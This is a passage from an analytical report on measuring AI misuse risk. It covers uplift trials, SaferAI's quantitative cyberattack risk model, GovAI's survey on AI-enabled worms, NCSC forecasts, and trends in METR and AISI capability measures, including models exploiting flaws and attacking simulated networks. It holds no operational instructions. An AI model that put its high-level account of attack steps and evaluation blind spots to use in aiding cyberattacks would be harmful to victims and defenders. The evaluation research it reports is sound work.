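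Making volunteers resemble attackers is much harder. Paid students working four hours a day have different motives from someone intent on mass murder, who might also have years to prepare, accomplices or a relevant degree. Paskov and colleagues suggest using companies' gradual product launches as natural experiments, because the people involved are real users. That could work for office software but would help little here, because attackers are very rare and hide what they are doing. Researchers can at least state which kind of person their result applies to.

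Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so they use safe stand-in tasks. These may be easier or harder than the real ones, and they cover only one route to a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and their virus was simpler to build than influenza. However, participants had only eight weeks. Paskov and colleagues recommend asking specialists before the trial how well the stand-ins match the real tasks, scoring intermediate steps as well as final success, and building a shared library of tasks to make results comparable. One of their interviewees warns that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others.

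### Results that arrive after the model has changed

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. According to METR, four people worked on the trial for more than a year, it cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four leading models while it was running. A company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR's author therefore proposes running a large trial about every six months, with quick written tests for each model in between. This works only if the company can tighten its safeguards after a trial reveals a danger, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

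A repeat of the same size might be too small to show whether AI helps. After seeing the first result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Reliably distinguishing 11% from the control group's 6.6% would take about 650 people in each group. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that newer models might raise completion rates above these forecasts, and then a smaller trial would be enough. Otherwise, researchers will have to rely on intermediate steps, where more people succeed.

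Control conditions also become outdated. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people wrote plans with either the AI developer's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant, and the company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. But comparing two AI models can't show whether either is more useful than the internet, so the conclusion has to depend on the quality of the plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory.

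Comparing a new model with its rivals is a reasonable way to measure what its release would add. But as with the staged release of GPT-2, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees calls this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers could detect the cumulative increase by including a third group that has only the internet, though AI gets harder to exclude from the internet every year.

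## A risk model of AI-aided cyberattacks

Uplift is only one part of a risk model. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to estimate all the parts for cyberattacks, where ordinary crime provides some data and analysts can express most of the harm in dollars. It published two reports in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

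### Small increases and small errors

The method calculates the expected harm from one kind of attack in a year by multiplying four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attackers each make five attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. They do $10 million of damage a year. Modest increases in all four factors triple it:

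| Factor | Without AI | Increase | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 1.3 times | 130 |
| Attempts per attacker | 5 | 1.4 times | 7 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1.5 times | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | 1.1 times | $1.1 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | 3 times | $30 million |

A trial that measured only the chance of success would predict $15 million and miss three-quarters of the extra harm.

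Errors multiply too, so an analyst who overestimates each of the four figures in the last column by 20% will get a total about twice as high as it should be (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). If each figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the harm could be anywhere from $1.9 million to $480 million.

Those extremes require all four errors to be in the same direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so if the factor of two marks a 95% range for each figure, the 95% range for the total is only about a factor of four either way, from $7.5 million to $120 million. But someone who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on every factor, so the true uncertainty is likely wider.

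### Scenarios, steps and harm without AI

Murray and colleagues first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, with attackers placed on a five-level scale from amateurs to the most capable states. They kept combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Four cybersecurity experts helped them reduce the list to nine. Because the team selected attacks they expected AI to help, the results for the nine scenarios cannot be averaged into an estimate for cybercrime as a whole.

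Next, the team split each scenario into the four factors and divided the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 categories, such as Initial Access and Lateral Movement (spreading from one computer to others on the same network). An attack succeeds only if every step in its scenario does. The 2% in the invented example might come from multiplying a 20% chance at Initial Access, 25% at Lateral Movement and 40% at Impact, the category for the damage itself. Raising the first two to 25% and 30% would bring the total to 3%. This method treats each step as either a success or a failure, although a real attacker might partly succeed, for example by copying half the files before someone notices.

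The third step is to estimate the harm attacks would cause without AI. The team took figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and news reports, mostly from the two or three years before criminals used AI widely, and had an expert check each scenario. The data are poor because victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations and attackers rarely discuss their failures. An analyst may therefore know roughly how many attacks succeeded but not how many were attempted, and so can't calculate the success rate.

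### Turning test scores into estimates

Murray and colleagues used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to represent what AI can do. They reviewed more than 20 and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each puzzle gives a rough measure of its difficulty. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes in which companies pay people to report them. In late 2025, the best AI results the researchers used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

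The team asked experts to estimate factors that benchmark scores don't measure, such as how many more criminals will try ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. It invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. They gave two rounds of estimates, following a version of the Delphi method. The team tied each factor to one benchmark and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. A typical question was how likely a given type of attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

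For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They explained their reasoning, discussed their disagreements in an online workshop, and then answered again on their own. A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

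The team had the resources to do this for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, it used five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each given a description of a different cybersecurity specialist to imitate. One human expert then checked their answers for implausible ones.

### Combining the estimates by simulation

Murray and colleagues connected the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run to each quantity from the quantities it depends on, with a rule for calculating its probability from theirs. The two benchmark scores are at the top, and arrows run from them to the factors. The chance of completing a step depends on a benchmark score and on whether the attacker completed the previous step. When an analyst enters a higher score, every factor below it changes, and so does the total. The analyst can therefore calculate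 the harm from an AI that doesn't exist yet, such as one that solves every task in both benchmarks.

The last step is Monte Carlo simulation, which carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. In the invented example, one draw might be 90 attackers, four attempts, 1% and $0.8 million, for a total of $2.9 million. The next might be 160 attackers, seven attempts, 4% and $1.5 million, for a total of $67 million. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

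In each draw, the simulation takes all its values from the same expert. Mixing experts within a draw would let an optimist's estimates cancel against a pessimist's, making the total look more certain than it is. The simulation adds no evidence to the experts' estimates, so if all nine share a mistake, the range will reflect it.

### Results for nine kinds of attack

The table shows how AI available in late 2025 changed the expected harm in each scenario. Level 1 attackers are amateurs and level 5 attackers work for leading states.

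| Attacker's level | Attack | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraudulent emails (phishing) | Increase, the largest of the nine |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Increase |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Increase |
| 3 | Overloading a service until it fails | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Decrease |
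| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Increase |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Increase |
| 5 | Espionage | Decrease |

The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could solve both benchmarks completely. Except in phishing, an attacker's skill had no clear relation to the benefit from AI. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

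The two decreases are suspicious, since a skilled attacker can simply ignore a tool that doesn't help. The simulated experts argued that current AI would mislead such attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues think the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty also played a part. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a curve whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

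Suppose the figures without AI are 10, 20 and 200 attackers, which average 48. A simulated expert gives 20, 25 and 30 with AI, which average 25. The best guess rises by a quarter, but the average falls by almost half because the expert left out the small chance of a very high number. The same habit may have hidden part of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

In nearly every scenario, the uncertainty grew with the AI's ability. With the human experts' estimates, a few very high draws pulled the average total above the middle half of the results. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on only one would not reduce it much.

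The human experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the original figure.

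### Simulated and human experts

Simulated and human experts can be compared on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance of completing a step, were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower.

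The formula multiplies three such quantities, so if each is 55% lower, the total is about 11 times lower (0.45³ ≈ 0.09). The human experts did estimate much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times larger.

The simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than the human experts did, but this may only be because all five were the same language model. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task, even though the team had told them that the first AI could solve both. Nobody has checked either set of estimates against actual crimes, so the human experts' estimates may also be wrong.

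Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions or treating them as forecasts. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to prepare for first. Even this use seems optimistic for the eight scenarios without human experts, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges may have turned two increases into decreases. The human estimates for small firms are better evidence, but they come from nine volunteers.

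### A $10 billion worm

In July 2026, Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, published a narrower risk model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. It covers malicious software that spreads between computers by itself and destroys or locks their data. They estimate that the two worst worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. Both used US National Security Agency attack code that hackers had leaked that April, and both appeared within two months of the leak.

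Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to launching a worm is getting hold of such powerful code. Willingness seems to be a smaller obstacle, because individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker.

Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered surveys between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 people in each round. They first estimated the risk in 2026 assuming that AI would not improve further. They then imagined that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write this kind of code within three months, and that anyone could download the AI without safeguards.

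| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, if AI does not improve | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, if the capability is widely available | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, if AI does not improve | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if the capability is widely available | $67 billion | $33 billion |

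Both groups estimated that a $10 billion worm would be roughly three times as likely if the capability were widely available. The experts put the chance at 41% in that case and 12% otherwise. If there were a 20% chance of the capability being widely available, the experts' figures would imply an overall chance of about 18% (0.2 × 41% + 0.8 × 12%).

The report gives both 2031 and 2032 as the experts' median forecast for the capability, and both 2029 and 2030 as the superforecasters'. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. An earlier Claude model had produced working attack code for a set of browser flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti now call the survey's dates conservative. They cannot rule out that a model like Mythos would meet their condition if anyone could download it without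 safeguards.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations, so the condition for the 41% estimate had not been met when the paper was written. Until it is met, a year without a worm that causes $10 billion in damage is no evidence against the estimate.

The survey also asked about two ways of limiting access: keeping the AI on the company's own servers with safeguards, and giving trusted defenders access four months before the general release. The median respondent in each group thought that either measure would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months would be long enough to fix so many flaws.

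### Thin evidence and fixed defences

Two benchmarks with 40 tasks each are a narrow basis for estimating the harm from cybercrime. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, yet phishing showed the largest increase. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that an AI's hacking scores give some indication of its other abilities. They would prefer uplift trials, but point out that it isn't possible to recruit a leading state's spies for them. Trials also measure only existing AI, whereas experts can estimate the effects of scores that no AI has reached yet.

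That is a good reason to use some indicator, but not these two in particular. SaferAI is working on adding others, including tests in simulated networks and records of real incidents. It will need them soon, because once AI can solve every puzzle in a benchmark, the score can't rise any further, even if the next AI is much more dangerous. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's 40 puzzles in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in late 2025.

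Another objection is that the risk model holds defences fixed, although attackers and defenders react to each other. In the invented example, AI raised the yearly harm from $10 million to $30 million. If firms responded by improving security, and this brought an attack's chance of success back down from 3% to 2%, the harm would fall to $20 million. But more profitable attacks might also attract more criminals.

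Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. This is reasonable for a forecast of the next year but less so for a hypothetical future AI, which defenders would have too. The team could also link the factors, so that higher profits lead to more attackers. But experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might make the total less accurate.

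The formula also works poorly for new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever attacked a factory's control systems, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. An expert has to guess the number of attackers with AI directly. Slow, diffuse harms are even harder to model. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for risks such as labour market disruption, where effects cascade over time and there are no separate attacks to count.

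### Asking experts for the total

Experts could instead read a description of a new AI and estimate the total yearly damage directly, allowing for better defences, new attacks and anything else the formula omits. If this works as well as the formula, splitting the damage into factors is unnecessary.

SaferAI's researchers reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to think about. Two people may answer a broad question differently because they are picturing different attacks. Splitting the total also helps a defender decide which step to make harder. Some older studies of expert judgement also found that people gave better answers when researchers broke a question into parts.

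The history of nuclear power suggests that a risk model can be useful even when its overall estimate is unreliable. In 1975 a US government study estimated the probability of reactor accidents by working through chains of failures. Critics attacked its numbers, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for parts of the study. But the study had also found that small faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had worried about, and in March a series of small faults led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The lesson may apply only partly to cyberattacks, because criminals can change their tactics in ways that reactor parts cannot.

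If experts agree about every factor but not about the total, they must disagree with the formula SaferAI chose for combining the factors. Asking them to estimate the total as well would reveal this disagreement. SaferAI would like to ask for both but says it has lacked the time and money.

GovAI's survey shows that direct answers can be unreliable too. Halstead and Righetti combined the experts' 12% chance of a $10 billion worm with a damage range of $10 billion to $100 billion, which gave an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year if AI does not improve (90% interval $0.47 billion to $12 billion). Asked directly about the damage from all such worms, the median expert in the same survey said $15 billion. Smaller worms could explain some of the difference, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest ones to do most of the damage and consider the $15 billion figure implausible.

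The two methods agreed more closely on the effect of AI, which multiplied the risk by roughly three to five in both. People may be able to judge how much worse AI would make something even if they don't know how bad it is now. But the agreement could also have arisen only because the participants had all read the same draft of GovAI's report, which the researchers had given them. Direct questions remain common. In May and June 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about financial losses from cybercrime for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

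### The NCSC's forecasts and the autumn of 2026

Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, states its forecasts in words instead of dollars, but the words stand for fixed probabilities. On the British government's scale, "almost certain" means a probability of at least about 95%, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "unlikely" means 25–35%. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, extended the forecast.

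On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were already fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks by following standard security advice.

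| Forecast | Made in | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | January 2024 | The direction was right, but the reported rise began eight months after the two years ended |
| To 2027, attackers will improve existing methods rather than invent new ones ("highly likely") | May 2025 | Correct so far |
| More kinds of attacker will gain access to AI tools ("highly likely") | May 2025 | Probably correct, since the tools are now cheap and easy to get |
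| Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" by 2027 | May 2025 | Undecided, because much depends on what counts as advanced |

The NCSC's best forecast was that AI would make familiar attacks faster and more common. This was more specific than a general warning, and organisations could act on it by fixing known weaknesses quickly. The agency was also right to say in 2025 that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws before their targets had patched them.

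It is less clear whether the 2024 forecast was right about timing. Attacks may well have increased before January 2026 too, but the NCSC has not published a count of AI-aided attacks that would show it. In 2024 it wrote that attacks growing in volume, complexity and impact would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. That is a weak test, because attacks can also increase when a war begins or a new criminal group forms.

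Nobody can test SaferAI's estimates against a "marked rise" without a number either. Murray and colleagues argue for numerical forecasts partly because such forecasts are easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, its builders know they have to revise it.

The reports from autumn 2026 raise a question about one of SaferAI's results. Its simulated experts estimated that AI would have a limited effect on the number of attempts per attacker, because criminals would lack the equipment and fear being caught. But the NCSC describes tools that search exhaustively, cost little and run at scale, which suggests that each attacker can now make many more attempts. Some of the rise could also come from new attackers, and the agency doesn't separate the two in its statement.

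SaferAI and the NCSC agree about phishing. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help unskilled attackers most with deceiving people, and SaferAI found its largest increase for amateur phishing. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the language model behind SaferAI's simulated experts may have been trained on the NCSC's forecast or on articles about it.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC now expects attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. Horne considers AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure likely by the same year, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). To make these forecasts testable, the NCSC would have to decide now which incidents will count as AI attacks and publish how many it records each month.

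## Extrapolating capability trends

GovAI asked experts to guess when AI would be able to write the code for a powerful worm. Forecasters can also estimate such dates by extrapolating trends, which requires a measure that can compare models from different years. The best-known measure, from METR, expresses a model's ability as a length of time.

### Ability in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes correctly half the time. If a model has a four-hour horizon, a skilled person would need about four hours for such a task, though the model may finish it in ten minutes.

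METR first times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time *x*:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (x/h)ˢ)

Here *h* is the horizon, since P is one half when *x* equals *h*, and *s* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a horizon of four hours and *s* = 1, the curve gives:

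| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 36 hours | 10% |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same curve (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). For the invented model, this horizon is one hour.

A July note by METR (2026) lists two weaknesses of the method. The method scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, which discards information about near misses. It also doesn't fully specify how much computing or other resources the model may use, and a model still making progress when the money runs out might succeed with a larger budget.

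### Three months' difference in doubling time

If the horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals, its length at a future date *t* is:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀, and *d* is the doubling time. Over twelve months, a doubling time of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times, while one of four months gives 2³, or 8 times. The gap widens quickly after that:

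| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | Time to get from 5 hours to 160 hours (a month of full-time work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 35 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 20 months |
| 3.5 months | 11 times | 116 times | 17.5 months |

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). From that starting point, the leading model's horizon a year later would be about 16 hours with the slower doubling time and 39 hours with the faster one.

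The horizons are quite uncertain. METR has only a few human completion times for some tasks, and it had to estimate the times for others because no person succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 changes h₀ but not *d*. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would shift the date of reaching any given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more capable testers tended to get the harder tasks, which outsiders can't check without more of its data.

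### How the pace changed

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it published a new version with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. On this version, horizons of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used METR's 80% horizons and got 4.2 months for the period since late 2024, or four months with Claude Mythos Preview included, as it reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

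The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. But when Epoch AI compared four measures, it found that one had not sped up, a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused on that setting in recent training, so the faster pace may be partly limited to the kinds of task they train for.

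The time-horizon scale can also exaggerate changes in the pace of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would seem to speed up as models went from 3 to 30 minutes, even if the underlying improvement were steady.

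Some analysts expected the faster pace to be temporary. Developers had spent little on reinforcement learning at first, so they could increase that spending very quickly until it roughly matched the cost of the rest of training. No slowdown was evident by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was also getting harder to measure. To distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 39-hour one, METR needs many tasks that take people several days. If three people each spent 40 hours on each of 30 such tasks, the total would be 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

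### Twice as fast at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time may keep shrinking, which would make the formula wrong. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

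Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The 1.4 estimate could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

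Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't judge this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which could be the same one-off gain arriving later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant rather than keep rising, as it should if AI is increasingly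 doing the research.

METR's July note gives a reason to doubt that AI working alone was responsible at that point. METR had AI agents compete with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents were better value than human researchers only for the first $3,000 or less of spending, and their gains were modest compared with what people had already achieved. But the experiment didn't cover researchers working with AI, which is how a company would get most of the help.

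Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is possible because research involves more than writing code. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026). The companies use different indices and periods, so their reports don't necessarily conflict, but neither company's trend is enough to establish a trend for the whole industry.

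### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave that piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. Pachocki hoped that developers would use such figures to agree on safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and at a rate of 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

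This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gives to the right piece of text was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%. The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later training made the models far more capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the speed-up of 2024.

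Forum user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks the break mostly reflects OpenAI solving its pretraining problems and applying two years of accumulated research at once. Such a catch-up would end, so extending the new trend for several years would be a mistake. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased OpenAI model scores even better, so the improvement did not end with the latest release, though this does not show how long it will last.

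Broader indices haven't shown the same break. On 5 December METR suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, a difference that a test of next-token prediction would not capture. METR regards this as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### The forecasts that were too slow

These changes exceeded several earlier expectations. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the loss figures as evidence against the belief that pretraining had stopped improving. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up.

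| Earlier expectation | Later measurement |
|---|---|
| Software horizons double every 7 months | About every 4 months since late 2024 |
| Hacking horizons double every 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | Every 4.7 months by February 2026, then two models well above that trend |
| Research speeds up by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | About 2 times at Anthropic, with wide uncertainty |
| Pretraining has reached a plateau | OpenAI's loss falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 |

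All four expectations were too slow, unlike the predictions that AI would flood elections with falsehoods. Forecasters can't fix this just by assuming a faster pace, because their forecasts would then be too fast if a gain turned out to be a one-off. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators at once and looking for breaks in their trends as well as extending them.

### Finding out too late

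A break in a trend is a useful warning only if someone measures it promptly. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses METR's time-horizon data to model the delay between AI acquiring a capability and a test detecting it. Bova assumes that AI keeps improving while evaluators have limited budgets. In the simulations, evaluators who continued with business as usual risked substantial delays.

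A calculation with invented numbers shows why the pace matters. Suppose a government wants to know when AI passes an eight-hour horizon but can test only every six months. If AI passes it the day after a test, the government finds out almost six months later. By then the horizon is about 14 hours if it doubles every seven months, and about 23 hours if it doubles every four.

Bova recommends wider use of METR's curve where it is suitable. An evaluator who looks only at eight-hour tasks needs many of them, and they are expensive to build. The curve also uses results from shorter tasks, so rising success on two-hour and four-hour tasks can show that the eight-hour threshold is near. But the curve can mislead if difficulty doesn't rise with the time humans need in the way it assumes, as Fithian found for short tasks.

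Anthropic may have detected its own acceleration late. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration in AI research and for relying on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months later, about one doubling at the recent pace.

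### Hacking tasks that ran out

AISI measures horizons for cyberattacks. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and measures horizons at an 80% success rate. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

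The doubling time of 4.7 months didn't depend much on any single model, since leaving one out gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the next two models outperformed the trend. If time horizons had grown at that rate from Sonnet 4.5's in September 2025, they would have reached about 45 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

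AISI can't say how far above the trend these models are, because its longest task takes 12 hours. A model that succeeds on six out of six tasks could still have a true success rate as low as about 61% on tasks of that kind. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

In a more realistic test, AISI lets models attack simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts and on another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. But the models started with access to the networks, which nobody was defending. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems.

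### From a longer horizon to more harm

A capability trend covers only the first step toward damage. The attackers in the NCSC's autumn 2026 reports often used cheap open models, while AISI's curve follows the most capable ones. If attackers' models were eight months behind and horizons doubled every four months, the attackers' horizon would be a quarter of the best model's. It would grow just as fast, but a forecast based on the best models would predict the harm eight months too early.

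The success rate that matters also depends on the harm. A hospital can't use a system that fails half the time, but a criminal who can easily retry may need only one success in ten. For the invented model described earlier, the 99% horizon is 2.4 minutes and the 10% horizon is 36 hours, so it could be too unreliable for careful work but still useful for attacks. But retrying helps only if the failures are partly random, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time.

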